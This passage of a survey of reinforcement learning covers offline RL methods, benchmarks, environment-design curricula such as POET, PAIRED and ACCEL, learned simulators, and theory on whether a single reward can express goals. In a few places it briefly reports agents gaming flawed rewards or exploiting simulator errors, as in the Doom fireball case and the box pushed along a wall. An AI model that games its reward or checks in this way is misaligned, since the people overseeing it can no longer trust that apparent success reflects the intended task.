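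BCQ matched or beat the recorded behaviour in every test, including one in which the demonstrator acted at random 30% of the time. Cloning did better than BCQ only when the data came from an expert without added noise. But a year later, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reported that existing batch methods trained on Atari data from a single policy failed to outperform that policy.

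A policy can stay close to the recorded data by matching how often people took each action or by taking only actions they took. If the human agents clicked two buttons equally often, a policy that must match those frequencies has to keep clicking both, while one that may use any button they used can always click the better one. Murphy gives this as a reason to restrict which actions a policy takes but not how often it takes them.

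### Lowering the value of unrecorded actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves every action available but lowers the estimates for those that the data don't support. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error, so that training minimises

α E[log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)] + ½ E[(r + γ max Q(s′, a″) − Q(s, a))²].

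Here a is the recorded action, the sum runs over all actions a′ in state s, and the maximum runs over all actions a″ in the next state. The term log Σ exp is a smooth version of the maximum, so the penalty is large when some action has a higher estimate than the recorded one. α sets the penalty's strength.

On the payment page, with Continue valued at 1 and Express at 1.5, the bracketed term in the penalty is log(e¹ + e¹·⁵) − 1, or about 0.97. Lowering Express to 0 reduces the term to 0.31, and lowering Express to −3 reduces it to 0.02. The squared error keeps Continue near its true value because there are records of what Continue earns. There are no such records for Express, so training lowers its value until it no longer affects the maximum.

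Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, CQL's estimate of its policy's value is no higher than the true value. The designer is therefore unlikely to deploy a policy that looks excellent but performs terribly. The policy may still be mediocre, since the penalty lowers the estimate for a useful shortcut in the same way as for a dead end.

### Asking for a high return

*Decision Transformer* removes the maximum, and with it the updates that spread the error. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, took the type of neural network behind modern language models and trained it to predict the next action in sequences of the form

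R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

where Rₜ is the return-to-go, the undiscounted sum of rewards from step t to the end of the episode. During training this number comes from the record. When the policy is in use, a person sets it. Asked for a return of 1, the model predicts what someone who went on to earn 1 would have done. After each step, the program subtracts the reward received from the amount still to earn.

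Stitching is hard for this method. In the example with the two groups of travellers, no sequence that starts on the flights page ends with a return of 1, so requesting that return from the flights page gives the model an input it never saw in training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls stitching the method's central limitation. One variant replaces the return-to-go with a value from Q-learning, which lets the method combine records again.

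Murphy notes that conditioning on returns can also fail dramatically in random environments, because a high return may be due to luck. Suppose a safe choice always pays 0.8, and a gamble pays 1 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every record with a return of 1 comes from the gamble, so a model conditioned on a return of 1 will gamble and earn 0.1 on average instead of 0.8.

### Scores on D4RL, and how people obtained them

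D4RL, a benchmark from Fu and colleagues, supplies recorded data for training and a simulator for the final test. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert. Chen and colleagues list these scores, averaged over three simulated robots.

| Source of the records | Cloning | CQL | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mediocre policy | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| All the practice of an agent on its way to that level | 23 | 41 | 62 |
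| Half mediocre policy, half expert | 59 | 91 | 101 |

When the records come from one mediocre policy, all three methods score the same. The newer methods do better when the records vary in quality, because they can pick out the better behavior. To test whether this selection explained their results, Chen and colleagues trained a policy to imitate only the best episodes. With plentiful data, this simple method could match or beat the others, but choosing how many episodes to keep required trials in the simulator.

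The methods differed more on other D4RL tasks. In the largest maze for a four-legged robot, where the agent had to combine parts of other trips, Kumar and colleagues reported a score of about 15 for CQL and 0 for every method they compared it with. No method reached 1 when learning from human demonstrations of moving a ball with a simulated hand.

These scores are less comparable than they look. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, point out that many papers tuned their settings by running policies in the simulator, often without reporting how many times. A team that trains twenty policies from logs, tests them all live and publishes the best has used live experience as well as the logs. Jackson and colleagues propose counting those tests as part of the method. They also found no method in the literature that was strong on every dataset.

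### Long tasks with a billion records

Newer work often uses *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 85 datasets. In its basic tasks, an agent must reach any goal it is given, using records that contain no rewards. Later papers also use the benchmark with ordinary rewards. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026), for example, includes tasks with very poor behaviour in the data and tasks that take many steps.

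More data alone does not solve the long tasks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) generated up to a billion steps for each of four tasks, a thousand times the usual amount. They tested cloning and three standard offline methods. None solved all four tasks, and all failed completely at the hardest, in which a robot arm must move eight cubes. The same methods succeeded with fewer cubes on data generated by the same script, so the failure was probably not caused by actions missing from the data. Much larger networks did not solve the problem either.

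Park and colleagues blame the number of steps. Each Q-learning target relies on the next estimate, so small errors add up. If every update adds a bias of 0.001, a task of 4,096 steps can accumulate a bias of about 4.1. An update that sums the actual rewards over 64 steps before using an estimate reduces the chain to 64 successive estimates, for a bias of 0.064. In a simple test task, agents with the 64-step update lost less performance as the task grew longer. The researchers' method, SHARSA, also divides the task between a policy that picks subgoals and one that reaches them.

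Results on at least one of these tasks have since improved quickly. In December 2025, *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) still described SHARSA as state of the art for long tasks. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports these success rates for a simulated humanoid in a giant maze, with a billion recorded steps: 3% for one-step updates, 42% for SHARSA, 78% for multi-step updates and 93% for its own method.

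However, *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that in some tasks no algorithm can shorten the horizon safely. For instance, a method that cuts booking records into short segments and ignores what follows each one cannot learn about a fee charged a month later.

### What the logs must contain

Theorists use the term "coverage" for the required overlap between the data and a policy. The strong version requires the data to include every action in every state that any policy could reach, which is rarely realistic. A weaker version requires only the states and actions that one good policy would visit. The learner may then be able to match that policy, provided it does not misjudge other policies.

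How often each action appears in the data also matters. Fujimoto and colleagues showed that if nothing is random, one record of each step a policy takes is enough to calculate its return exactly. With randomness, an exact answer may require infinitely many records. Suppose a good policy would click a certain button half the time, but the human agents clicked it once in 200 visits. A thousand recorded visits would then contain about five clicks.

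No algorithm can learn what a button does from logs in which nobody clicks it. Suppose two booking sites differ only in their Express button, which completes the booking at once on one site and charges the traveller twice on the other. If the human agents always clicked Continue, both sites produce the same logs. An algorithm trained on these logs will treat the sites alike, so whether it clicks Express or avoids it, it will be wrong on one of them. A larger network or more records of Continue would not help.

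A learner can still guess well if Express resembles buttons it already knows. But that knowledge has to come from outside the logs, for example from other sites or from pretraining a language model on text, and the learner cannot use these logs to confirm it.

### Clicks, page visits and demonstrations

Digital work produces enormous logs, but a list of page visits has no rewards and often no clear purpose. OGBench's approach partly solves this by treating a page that someone reached as the goal. If a traveller went from the home page to the baggage rules, the learner can use that route to learn how to reach the baggage page, even if the traveller was looking for something else.

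It is harder to learn from recorded data what an action caused. Suppose human travel agents phone the airline only when a booking already looks doubtful, perhaps because of an email that the log leaves out. Of the bookings they phone about, 30% fail, compared with 2% of the rest. A learner trained without the email would estimate that phoning makes bookings fail, though it may have saved many. BCQ and CQL don't correct this mistake, because they guard against actions that are rare in the data, and both phoning and not phoning are common. The company could make the comparison fair by choosing at random whether to phone in a small share of cases, but that would require a live experiment.

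The usual way to test a new policy on old logs is to give more weight to records in which the old policy happened to do what the new one would do. If the new policy shows an advertisement 90% of the time and the old one showed it 1% of the time, each such record counts 90 times, so a few lucky sales can determine the estimate. Fu and colleagues cite a 2017 advertising competition in which this kind of estimate could not reliably distinguish the best entries from the baseline, even with a dataset of unprecedented size.

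### Logs followed by live practice

Many projects therefore train the agent on records first and then let it practise, which researchers call offline-to-online training. AlphaStar, for example, imitated human games before playing its own. The records give the agent a reasonable start, and live practice can supply the results of actions missing from the records.

Performance often drops at first when an agent moves from recorded data to live practice. Suppose conservative training has given the Continue button on the payment page an estimated value of 0.2, when its true value is 1. In live practice the agent tries saving the booking for later and finds that this is worth 0.5. Since 0.5 is more than 0.2, the agent switches to the worse button until further trials correct the estimate for Continue. Calibrated Q-learning reduces this problem by stopping the penalty from pushing estimates below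 the value of a reference policy, such as the recorded behaviour.

Cloned policies also need live practice to learn how to recover from their own mistakes. If a clone makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without one. After a mistake, it may be on a page that no demonstrator visited, with no example of how to get back. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, runs the current policy, collects an expert's choice of action in the states it reached, adds these choices to the data and trains again. The expert's time is expensive, but the new examples cover the states where the policy goes wrong.

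How much practice an agent needs depends on what is missing from the logs. It may learn that Express is a dead end from one click, but it may have to make hundreds of bookings to learn how often a tight connection fails.

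## 2019–2026: training worlds that change with the learner

Live practice can only teach an agent about what its practice world contains. Procgen's generated levels gave agents more variety, but the program drew them in the same way however well an agent was doing, so beginners got many levels that were far too hard and experts got many that they had already mastered. Self-play avoids this by adjusting the opponent, though the board or map stays the same. From 2019 onwards, researchers adapted the world itself, using systems that choose or build new training tasks according to what the agent can already do. Each task still has a reward, but the supply of tasks changes as the agent learns.

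### POET: obstacle courses that grow harder

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) trained simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground. On every course, a walker earns reward for moving forward, loses a little for tilting its body or straining its joints, and loses 100 points if it falls. To solve a course, it must reach the end with at least 230 points.

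POET keeps a collection of courses, each paired with its own agent. It starts with one flat course and an untrained agent, then repeats three operations:

1. Once an agent scores 200 on its course, the program makes mutated copies of the course, with random changes such as wider gaps or higher stumps.
2. Every agent trains on its own course.
3. From time to time, the program tries each agent on the other courses. If a visitor does better than the agent already there, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

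A random change can make a course impossible or leave it trivial, so POET tests each mutated copy before adding it to the collection. An agent must score between 50 and 300 on the copy, which suggests that it can make some progress but still has something to learn. POET gives priority to the copies that differ most from earlier courses, and drops the oldest course when the collection is full.

The agents learned by evolution strategies, a method that tries many random variations of a network's weights and moves the weights toward the variations that score higher. Wang and colleagues then used the same method to train new agents directly on five of the hard courses that POET had created and solved. They made five attempts at each course, and the best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below the 230 needed to solve a course.

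The directly trained agents had learned to walk up to the first big obstacle and stop. Because falling is penalized, this is a sensible choice for a poor jumper. Suppose a walker has 18 points when it reaches a gap. It keeps them if it stops, ends with −82 if it jumps and falls, and finishes with 230 if it clears the gap. Jumping is then worth the risk only if it succeeds at least about one time in three. A beginner succeeds much less often, so it learns to stand still and never gets the practice that would make jumping worthwhile. On an easier course with narrow gaps, the same reward teaches it to jump.

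A hand-made curriculum did not match POET's results. Wang and colleagues started each agent on flat ground and raised the obstacles step by step toward a course POET had solved, using as much computation as POET had needed. The agents often managed the easiest group of target courses but fell well short of the harder ones.

Transfer between courses seems to explain much of the difference. In one run, the agent on the flat course had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. Its copy on a course with small stumps kept stumbling and eventually learned to stand up. POET then moved this upright agent back to the flat course, where it reached 349 points after further training. The crouching agent reached only 309 with the same amount of training. When the researchers switched transfer off, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest category.

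These comparisons favour POET in one respect, because the researchers picked the test courses from those POET had already solved. Direct training might do better on some courses that POET would never produce. POET also cannot aim for a particular course, so a designer who needs a robot to climb a specific staircase has no guarantee that POET will produce one that can.

#### Enhanced POET

The original POET could vary only a few features, such as gap width, and eventually ran out of new courses. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced these features with a small neural network that computes the height of the ground at each horizontal position. Mutations can add parts to the network, so the terrain can become more and more intricate.

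This made it harder to measure how different two courses are, since they no longer had gap widths to compare. Enhanced POET instead compares how the courses rank the agents. If agents A, B and C finish in the same order on two courses, the distance between the courses is 0, even if the ground looks quite different. If the order is reversed, the ranks change from (0.5, 0, −0.5) to (−0.5, 0, 0.5), a distance of about 1.4. The measure doesn't depend on anything specific to walking, so it could also compare mazes or card games. On the old terrain, it produced as much variety as the hand-made measure but needed about 82% more computation.

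The researchers measured progress by counting the new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for every agent produced so far and that the system later solved. In the original POET, this count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. In Enhanced POET, it was still rising at 60,000, though a little more slowly after 30,000 because harder courses take longer to solve. Direct training again failed on most of the later courses, this time with PPO as well. The researchers expect even this system to run out of new courses eventually, since a two-legged walker can cross only so many kinds of ground.

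### PAIRED: a teacher and two learners

POET's limits of 50 and 300 points suit one walking game, and a designer would need new ones for a maze or a website. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) looked for a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the game. They called the general problem unsupervised environment design. The designer leaves some features of the world open, such as the position of the walls in a maze, and a program sets them to suit the learner.

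The simplest method is to generate training worlds at random, which researchers call domain randomisation. But blocks scattered at random hardly ever form a maze. An alternative is a worst-case teacher, a second agent that builds the worlds and gets more reward when the learner gets less. It soon learns to wall off the goal, since this is the surest way to keep the learner's reward at zero, and the learner gains nothing from practising in such a world.

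Dennis and colleagues rewarded the teacher for the learner's regret, the gap between the best return achievable on a level and the return the agent gets. If U(π) is the return of policy π on a level and π* is the best policy for that level, then

Regret(π) = U(π*) − U(π).

A sealed maze has no regret because even the best policy earns 0. Nobody knows the best policy for a newly built level, however, so their method, PAIRED, trains a second learner, the antagonist, to stand in for it. The agent they want to train is the protagonist, and the teacher's reward is

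U(antagonist) − U(protagonist).

The antagonist also trains to widen the gap between its return and the protagonist's, while the protagonist trains to narrow it. The protagonist cannot affect the antagonist's return on a given level, so it can narrow the gap only by earning more of the ordinary reward for reaching the goal.

Suppose the learners earn more for reaching the goal sooner, and the teacher can build four mazes.

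| Maze | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | Worst-case teacher earns | PAIRED teacher earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Short maze | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Long maze | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sealed goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worst-case teacher currently gets the same reward from the long maze and the sealed goal, but only the sealed goal will keep the protagonist's reward at 0 as the protagonist improves. The PAIRED teacher gets the most reward from the short maze, the easiest one the protagonist hasn't mastered. The antagonist finishes that maze quickly, so the gap between the two agents' rewards is larger there than in the long maze. Once the protagonist also gets 0.8 in the short maze, the teacher gets no reward from it and has to move on to the long one.

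If training reaches an equilibrium in which the teacher and antagonist have jointly chosen their best reply to the protagonist, the protagonist has a minimax regret policy, meaning that no other policy has a smaller maximum regret across levels. If success and failure are also clearly distinct and a single policy can solve every solvable level, the protagonist will solve them all too. However, training is not guaranteed to reach such an equilibrium.

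In tests on human-designed mazes they had never seen, PAIRED agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and another called Maze in 18%. Agents trained by a worst-case teacher succeeded in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained on random levels failed every time. These rates are low for fairly simple puzzles, but the PAIRED teacher had built maze-like walls without being told to.

The antagonist is an imperfect stand-in for the best possible player. If both learners fail on a solvable level, the gap between their scores is 0, so the teacher gets no more reward for it than for a sealed maze. The teacher's task is also hard to learn, because it places one block at a time and gets its reward only after the learners have tried the finished level. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) made PAIRED perform comparably to newer methods, partly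 by adding a bonus that keeps the teacher's and learners' choices varied.

### ACCEL: editing the levels that worked

The newer methods did not use a trained teacher. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) draws levels at random, estimates the agent's regret on each and keeps the highest-scoring ones for training. This works surprisingly well, but random draws are less likely to produce useful levels as the number of features per level grows. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which combines PLR's regret scores with POET's mutations.

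ACCEL starts with simple levels, such as empty rooms. After the agent has trained on a stored level, ACCEL makes a few random edits to it, perhaps adding a block or moving the goal. It then runs the agent on the edited level without training and stores the level only if the estimated regret is high. The method relies on similar levels having similar regret, so that small changes to a useful level will often produce another useful one.

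With no antagonist, the program estimates regret from the agent's own predictions. At each step, it compares the reward the agent went on to receive with what its value function had predicted. It counts only the cases where the reward was higher than predicted, and averages the result. A high average suggests that the agent has more to gain on that level.

After training on small mazes, ACCEL agents solved 53% of much larger ones measuring 51 by 51 squares. PLR agents solved 25%, and the other methods failed completely. The successful agents roughly followed a wall on their left, which works in any maze whose walls are all connected.

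ACCEL also produced walking courses about as hard as POET's, with less than 0.5% of the training. It trained one agent for all of its courses, whereas POET trains a specialist for each. On new courses from POET's hardest category, this agent succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 1% for an agent trained with PLR. It did poorly on six courses modelled on ones that POET's specialists had solved. Parker-Holder and colleagues see a trade-off, because a specialist may cross terrain that the general agent cannot but may have learned little that carries over to other courses.

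### When the largest regret teaches nothing

PAIRED, PLR and ACCEL all use high regret as a sign that the agent has something to learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where regret is high but the agent has nothing left to learn. Two corridors each end in a T-junction. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, but the agent can't see which corridor it is in. Reaching the goal earns 1 and the wrong turn earns −1. The best the agent can do is guess, for an average of 0. An agent that knew which side the goal was on would earn 1, so the guessing agent's regret is 1, and practice can't reduce it.

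Suppose the program can also choose ordinary mazes, where the reward is at most 0.9. Regret in these mazes can't exceed 0.9, which is less than the regret at the T-junctions. A program that always picks the environment with the highest regret therefore keeps choosing T-junctions, and the agent never learns to solve the mazes. The agent's policy still counts as a minimax regret policy, because no policy could lower the regret at the T-junctions. An agent gets stuck in much the same way in the noisy-TV problem.

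Beukman and colleagues tested this using exact regret instead of the usual estimates. In one game, the agent chose among 64 levers, earning 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. The correct lever was visible on some levels and hidden on the others, where rewards and penalties were ten times as large. A random guess on a hidden level earned about −9.7 on average when 10 was possible, for a regret of 19.7. Regret on a visible level could never exceed 2. The PLR agent trained almost entirely on hidden levels, and afterwards it failed even when the correct lever was visible.

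Their remedy, ReMiDi, first trains the agent on the highest-regret levels, then sets aside those levels and any that look the same to the agent. It then trains on the highest-regret levels that remain, without changing the agent's behaviour in the earlier situations. The resulting agent still guessed when the answer was hidden but always picked the correct lever when the answer was visible.

The researchers built these tests to contain regret that cannot be removed, and they acknowledge that such regret had rarely caused problems on earlier benchmarks. In many benchmarks, one policy can do well on every level. Common regret estimates are also so inexact that the program may not settle on the worst levels.

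Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, examined how inexact those estimates are. They collected 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, spread evenly from levels the agent never solved to levels it always solved, and computed two standard scores for each. One was the average of pleasant surprises described above. The other was the agent's best return so far on the level minus its current prediction. They compared these with what they call learnability,

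p(1 − p),

where p is the share of attempts in which the agent solves the level. Learnability is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds 90% of the time, and 0 when it always or never succeeds.

The score based on the best return did not correlate with learnability and rose slightly with the success rate. The other score correlated weakly with learnability but varied so much that it also picked out levels the agent had already mastered. Both scores depend on the agent's predictions of its own return, and the researchers suspect that these predictions are poor when the robot can see only part of its surroundings.

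They then chose levels directly by learnability. Their method runs the agent on thousands of random levels, keeps the most learnable, and trains on a mixture of those and fresh random ones. It beat PLR and ACCEL when the researchers tested each agent on the solvable levels where it performed worst. The differences were much smaller on average levels, so average scores alone could miss most of the benefit.

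In the single-robot task, the researchers could also use a score very close to true regret, and it worked about as well as learnability. This supports the idea behind PAIRED, but only if a program first removes the unsolvable levels. Without that filter, the score equalled the failure rate, so levels that nobody could solve scored highest.

Learnability applies only to tasks with a yes-or-no outcome and no randomness in the world, and measuring it takes many extra trial runs, which are practical only in a fast simulator. Choosing tasks by learnability would not avoid the T-junction either. An agent that guesses at random succeeds there half the time, which gives the highest possible learnability, 0.25, although there is nothing to learn.

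### Changing the goal as well as the map

In the maze and walking experiments, the agent always has the same aim. DeepMind's XLand, a three-dimensional world of coloured objects, ramps and platforms for up to three players, varies the aim too. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built XLand's goals from statements that are either true or false at any moment, such as "I am holding the purple sphere" or "the opponent can see me". The basic relations are "near", "on", "seeing" and "holding", and their opposites.

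A goal lists one or more options, and each option lists statements that must all be true at once. If φᵢⱼ is 1 when statement j of option i is true and 0 otherwise, the reward at each step is

r = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ.

The minimum over an option's statements is 1 only if all of them hold, and the maximum over the options is 1 if at least one option is fully met. Suppose the goal is to hold a purple sphere near a yellow one, or to be near the yellow sphere with an opponent in sight. A player who stands by the yellow sphere with empty hands and the opponent in sight fails the first option but meets the second, so it earns 1 for that step. Hide-and-seek needs only one statement per player, "I see the opponent" for the seeker and "the opponent does not see me" for the hider.

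The reward therefore differs from game to game, but one fixed formula produces every reward from a fixed vocabulary. The agent is told its goal but not its reward, so it has to recognise from what it sees whether it has met the goal. A full task consists of a map, a set of other players, and a goal for each player. The other players' skill also affects how hard the task is.

Stooke and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed mixture of these tasks did not produce a generally capable agent. Their system drew random tasks and kept those on which a simple control policy scored badly and the current agent often did better, but seldom very well. This selection was an especially important improvement over sampling tasks uniformly. It resembles POET's test for courses that are neither too easy nor too hard, except that the criteria could also change during training.

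Agents were trained in generations. Each new generation first learned to imitate the best agent of the previous one, then surpassed it by training on its own. Earlier agents remained as teammates and opponents. The possible rewards differed widely between games, so the researchers rescaled each score to make results comparable. They also looked at the whole range of tasks, including those on which the agent did worst, because an average could have risen while the agent failed completely at some tasks.

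By the end, the agent had trained on about 700,000 different games. It earned some reward on every test task that a human could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek, capture the flag and tag that the researchers had kept out of training. Earning some reward is a modest standard, since a game lasts 900 steps and the agent only has to meet the goal for one of them. The agent often seemed to experiment, moving objects around until it recognised that its goal was met. With 100 million more training steps on a new task, which took about half an hour on DeepMind's hardware, it could improve greatly, often on tasks where an agent trained from scratch failed.

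DeepMind's next system, the Adaptive Agent or AdA (2023), faced tasks with hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. It got several attempts at each task, and its network could remember what it found out from one attempt to the next. On unfamiliar tasks it improved over a few attempts about as quickly as human players did, without any change to its weights. Larger networks, longer memories and a richer supply of tasks all helped. But the gains levelled off late in training, even though the task generator could produce billions of combinations. These combinations all drew on the same objects and kinds of rule, so the agent may have learned less and less from new ones.

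### Language models that choose or write the tasks

A new, learnable task may still not be worth learning. An agent that can collect two pieces of wood can probably learn to collect three, then four, and a program that selects tasks only by whether they are learnable might never move on to building a shelter. OMNI, which Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune introduced in 2023, uses a language model to predict which learnable tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent can already do. In simulated worlds with many trivial task variations, agents learned more with this filter than when tasks were chosen at random or by learning progress alone.

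The language model's judgement of what is interesting is another proxy. It is learned from human writing, so it may exclude an odd-looking task that would have been a useful step, such as the course with stumps where POET's crouching walker learned to stand up.

OMNI could choose only from tasks that people had made available. Its 2024 successor, OMNI-EPIC, has a language model write the program for a new simulated world, along with the reward and the test for success. This greatly increases the supply of tasks, but each one has its own reward rule, which may contain a mistake, and a designer can't carefully check thousands of rules. For example, if the task is to push a box through a door and the program checks only whether the box has moved two metres, the agent can earn full reward by pushing it along the wall.

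*Dreaming in Code* (2026) uses this approach to train an agent for one large game, Craftax, in which players gather materials, make tools and fight through a series of dungeons. An agent that starts out acting randomly almost never reaches the later fights, so it gets almost no practice at them. The method has a language model write altered versions of the game that bridge the gap between the agent's current skills and those fights. Agents trained this way earned more reward on average than those trained with the strongest competing method, and they won some late fights that agents trained with earlier methods never won. Because the full game serves as a common final test, researchers can tell when the invented worlds have failed to teach anything useful, which is harder when a system has no particular goal.

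### Simulators learned from recordings

Someone has to program the physics and objects of all these worlds, or at least the engine that a language model writes code for. A learned simulator is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens next, given what has happened so far and the agent's action. An agent can then practise inside the network's predictions.

The agent can also learn to exploit the network's mistakes. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent in a learned version of a *Doom* level where monsters throw fireballs. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing but didn't work in the real game. Making the network's predictions more random reduced the problem, because the agent could no longer rely on a particular error.

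Newer simulators are far more detailed. DeepMind's Dreamer 4 (2025) learned a model of *Minecraft* from recorded play and trained its agent inside that model. The agent could then find diamonds in the real game, which takes thousands of correct steps, but it rarely succeeded. Like any offline learner, it was limited by what the recordings contained.

Genie 3, which DeepMind announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a world that a person or an agent can move through in real time. Agents could take a limited range of actions in these worlds, which stayed consistent for only a few minutes. That is long enough to practise finding a red door in a warehouse, but much too short for longer tasks like those in *Minecraft*.

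Genie 3 generates the scene but not a reward. In November 2025, DeepMind presented SIMA 2, a game-playing agent. DeepMind used its language model Gemini to propose tasks and score the agent's attempts, including in worlds that Genie 3 had generated. Because one network predicts the world and another supplies the reward, training could reward the agent for exploiting errors in either.

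## 2021–2026: what theory says about one reward and open-ended worlds

The reward in all these systems is one number at each step, whether a game, an engineer or a language model supplies it. In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021), in *Reward is enough*, went further and proposed that we can understand intelligence and all its abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel that maximises its survival time has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and watch for predators, though its reward covers only survival. This claim is about which abilities an agent will develop by pursuing a reward, whereas the earlier one is about which goals a reward can express.

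Neither claim implies that the right reward is easy to find. A reward for finishing *CoastRunners* quickly would have been easy to state, but OpenAI still trained its agent on the wrong one. This section covers theory on whether a correct reward exists at all, and whether an agent with a fixed reward must eventually run out of things to learn.

### When one number has to cover several aims

Silver and colleagues acknowledge that agents may have several objectives, but argue that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of them. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that weighting rules out some reasonable choices. Suppose a travel assistant scores each trip from 0 to 10 on cheapness and on comfort.

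| Trip | Cheapness | Comfort | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night bus | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Business class | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Ordinary flight | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With a weight w on cheapness and 1 − w on comfort, the bus scores 10w, business class scores 10(1 − w), and the ordinary flight always scores 4. Either the bus or business class always scores at least 5, so the assistant never books the ordinary flight. Yet a traveller who wants to avoid both high prices and discomfort would choose it.

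A single number still works in this case if the designer rewards the assistant for the lower of the two scores, which is 0, 0 and 4, so the problem is adding weighted scores, not using one number. Other goals are harder to capture this way. Suppose the traveller always wants the safest trip and looks at the price only when two trips are equally safe. Any weight on price, however small, lets a large enough saving outweigh a small enough loss of safety. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no single number can represent this kind of ordering in general, though one can when safety and price have only a few possible levels.

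They also argue that separate scores help when priorities change. If the company decides that comfort matters twice as much, an assistant that learned only combined totals has to learn again. An assistant that kept the scores separate can learn about several trade-offs at once and switch between them almost immediately.

Their evidence from biology is less convincing. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days, and they conclude that one reward signal could not combine the two. But a single reward could give hunger more weight the longer an animal goes without food.

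A list of scores also doesn't determine which action to take. Someone still needs a rule for trading comfort against money, and if that rule is consistent enough, it combines the scores into a single number again. Keeping the scores separate is still useful while people are working out the rule. *LEMUR* (2026) notes that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback can merge distinct criteria into one reward. Its method learns a separate reward model from each stream of feedback and trains a set of policies that make different trade-offs.

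### A task that no Markov reward can express

Reinforcement learning usually uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that Markov rewards cannot express some simple tasks. In one of their definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies earn the highest possible return and every other policy earns less.

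Their clearest counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. For example, a robot might lay two tables in turn, putting either red or blue napkins on each. The owner doesn't mind which table gets which colour, as long as the colours differ. Let a and b be the rewards for red and blue at the first table, and c and d the discounted rewards for red and blue at the second.

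| First table | Second table | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | a + d | Yes |
| Blue | Red | b + c | Yes |
| Red | Red | a + c | No |
| Blue | Blue | b + d | No |

The two acceptable returns add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies earn the highest return, say 10 each, the other two must also total 20. Neither can earn more than 10, so they earn 10 each as well. The robot then gets no extra reward for making the tables differ. The designer can't make both acceptable policies earn even slightly more than the other two, because the totals would no longer match.

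For a similar reason, a Markov reward can't express "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the agent's position. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds the task of playing rock, paper and scissors equally often. Any Markov reward that makes this policy optimal must make each of the three moves optimal, so playing rock every time is just as good.

The designer can solve the napkin problem by including the first table's napkin colour in the state and giving a reward of 1 for a different colour on the second table. The colour on the first table matters to the owner even though it doesn't affect what the robot can do next.

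Abel and colleagues tested how common tasks with no suitable reward are by choosing sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, 200 sets for each setting. Nearly every setting had some of these tasks, and the share of tasks with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the tasks were random, the results don't show how often an engineer would encounter one that has no suitable reward.

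They also found an efficient way to check whether a suitable reward exists in a finite environment that the designer knows exactly. A policy's return is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy earns each one, so "policy 1 must earn more than policy 2" is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard method, either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that there are none.

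Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without any single reward that works in both. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face may therefore be unable to write one correct reward in advance, even if each possible environment has a suitable reward for the task.

### The conditions for a single reward

Abel and colleagues started with policies, but Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, started with outcomes and worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does. Because actions have uncertain results, the preference must also cover gambles, such as a 70% chance of one history and a 30% chance of another. A Markov reward can express the preference if and only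 if the preference satisfies five axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, one is better or both are equally good | Refusing to rank justice against mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C | Preferring train to bus, bus to plane and plane to train |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of C to both A and B doesn't change which is better | Booking the best trips within an average budget |
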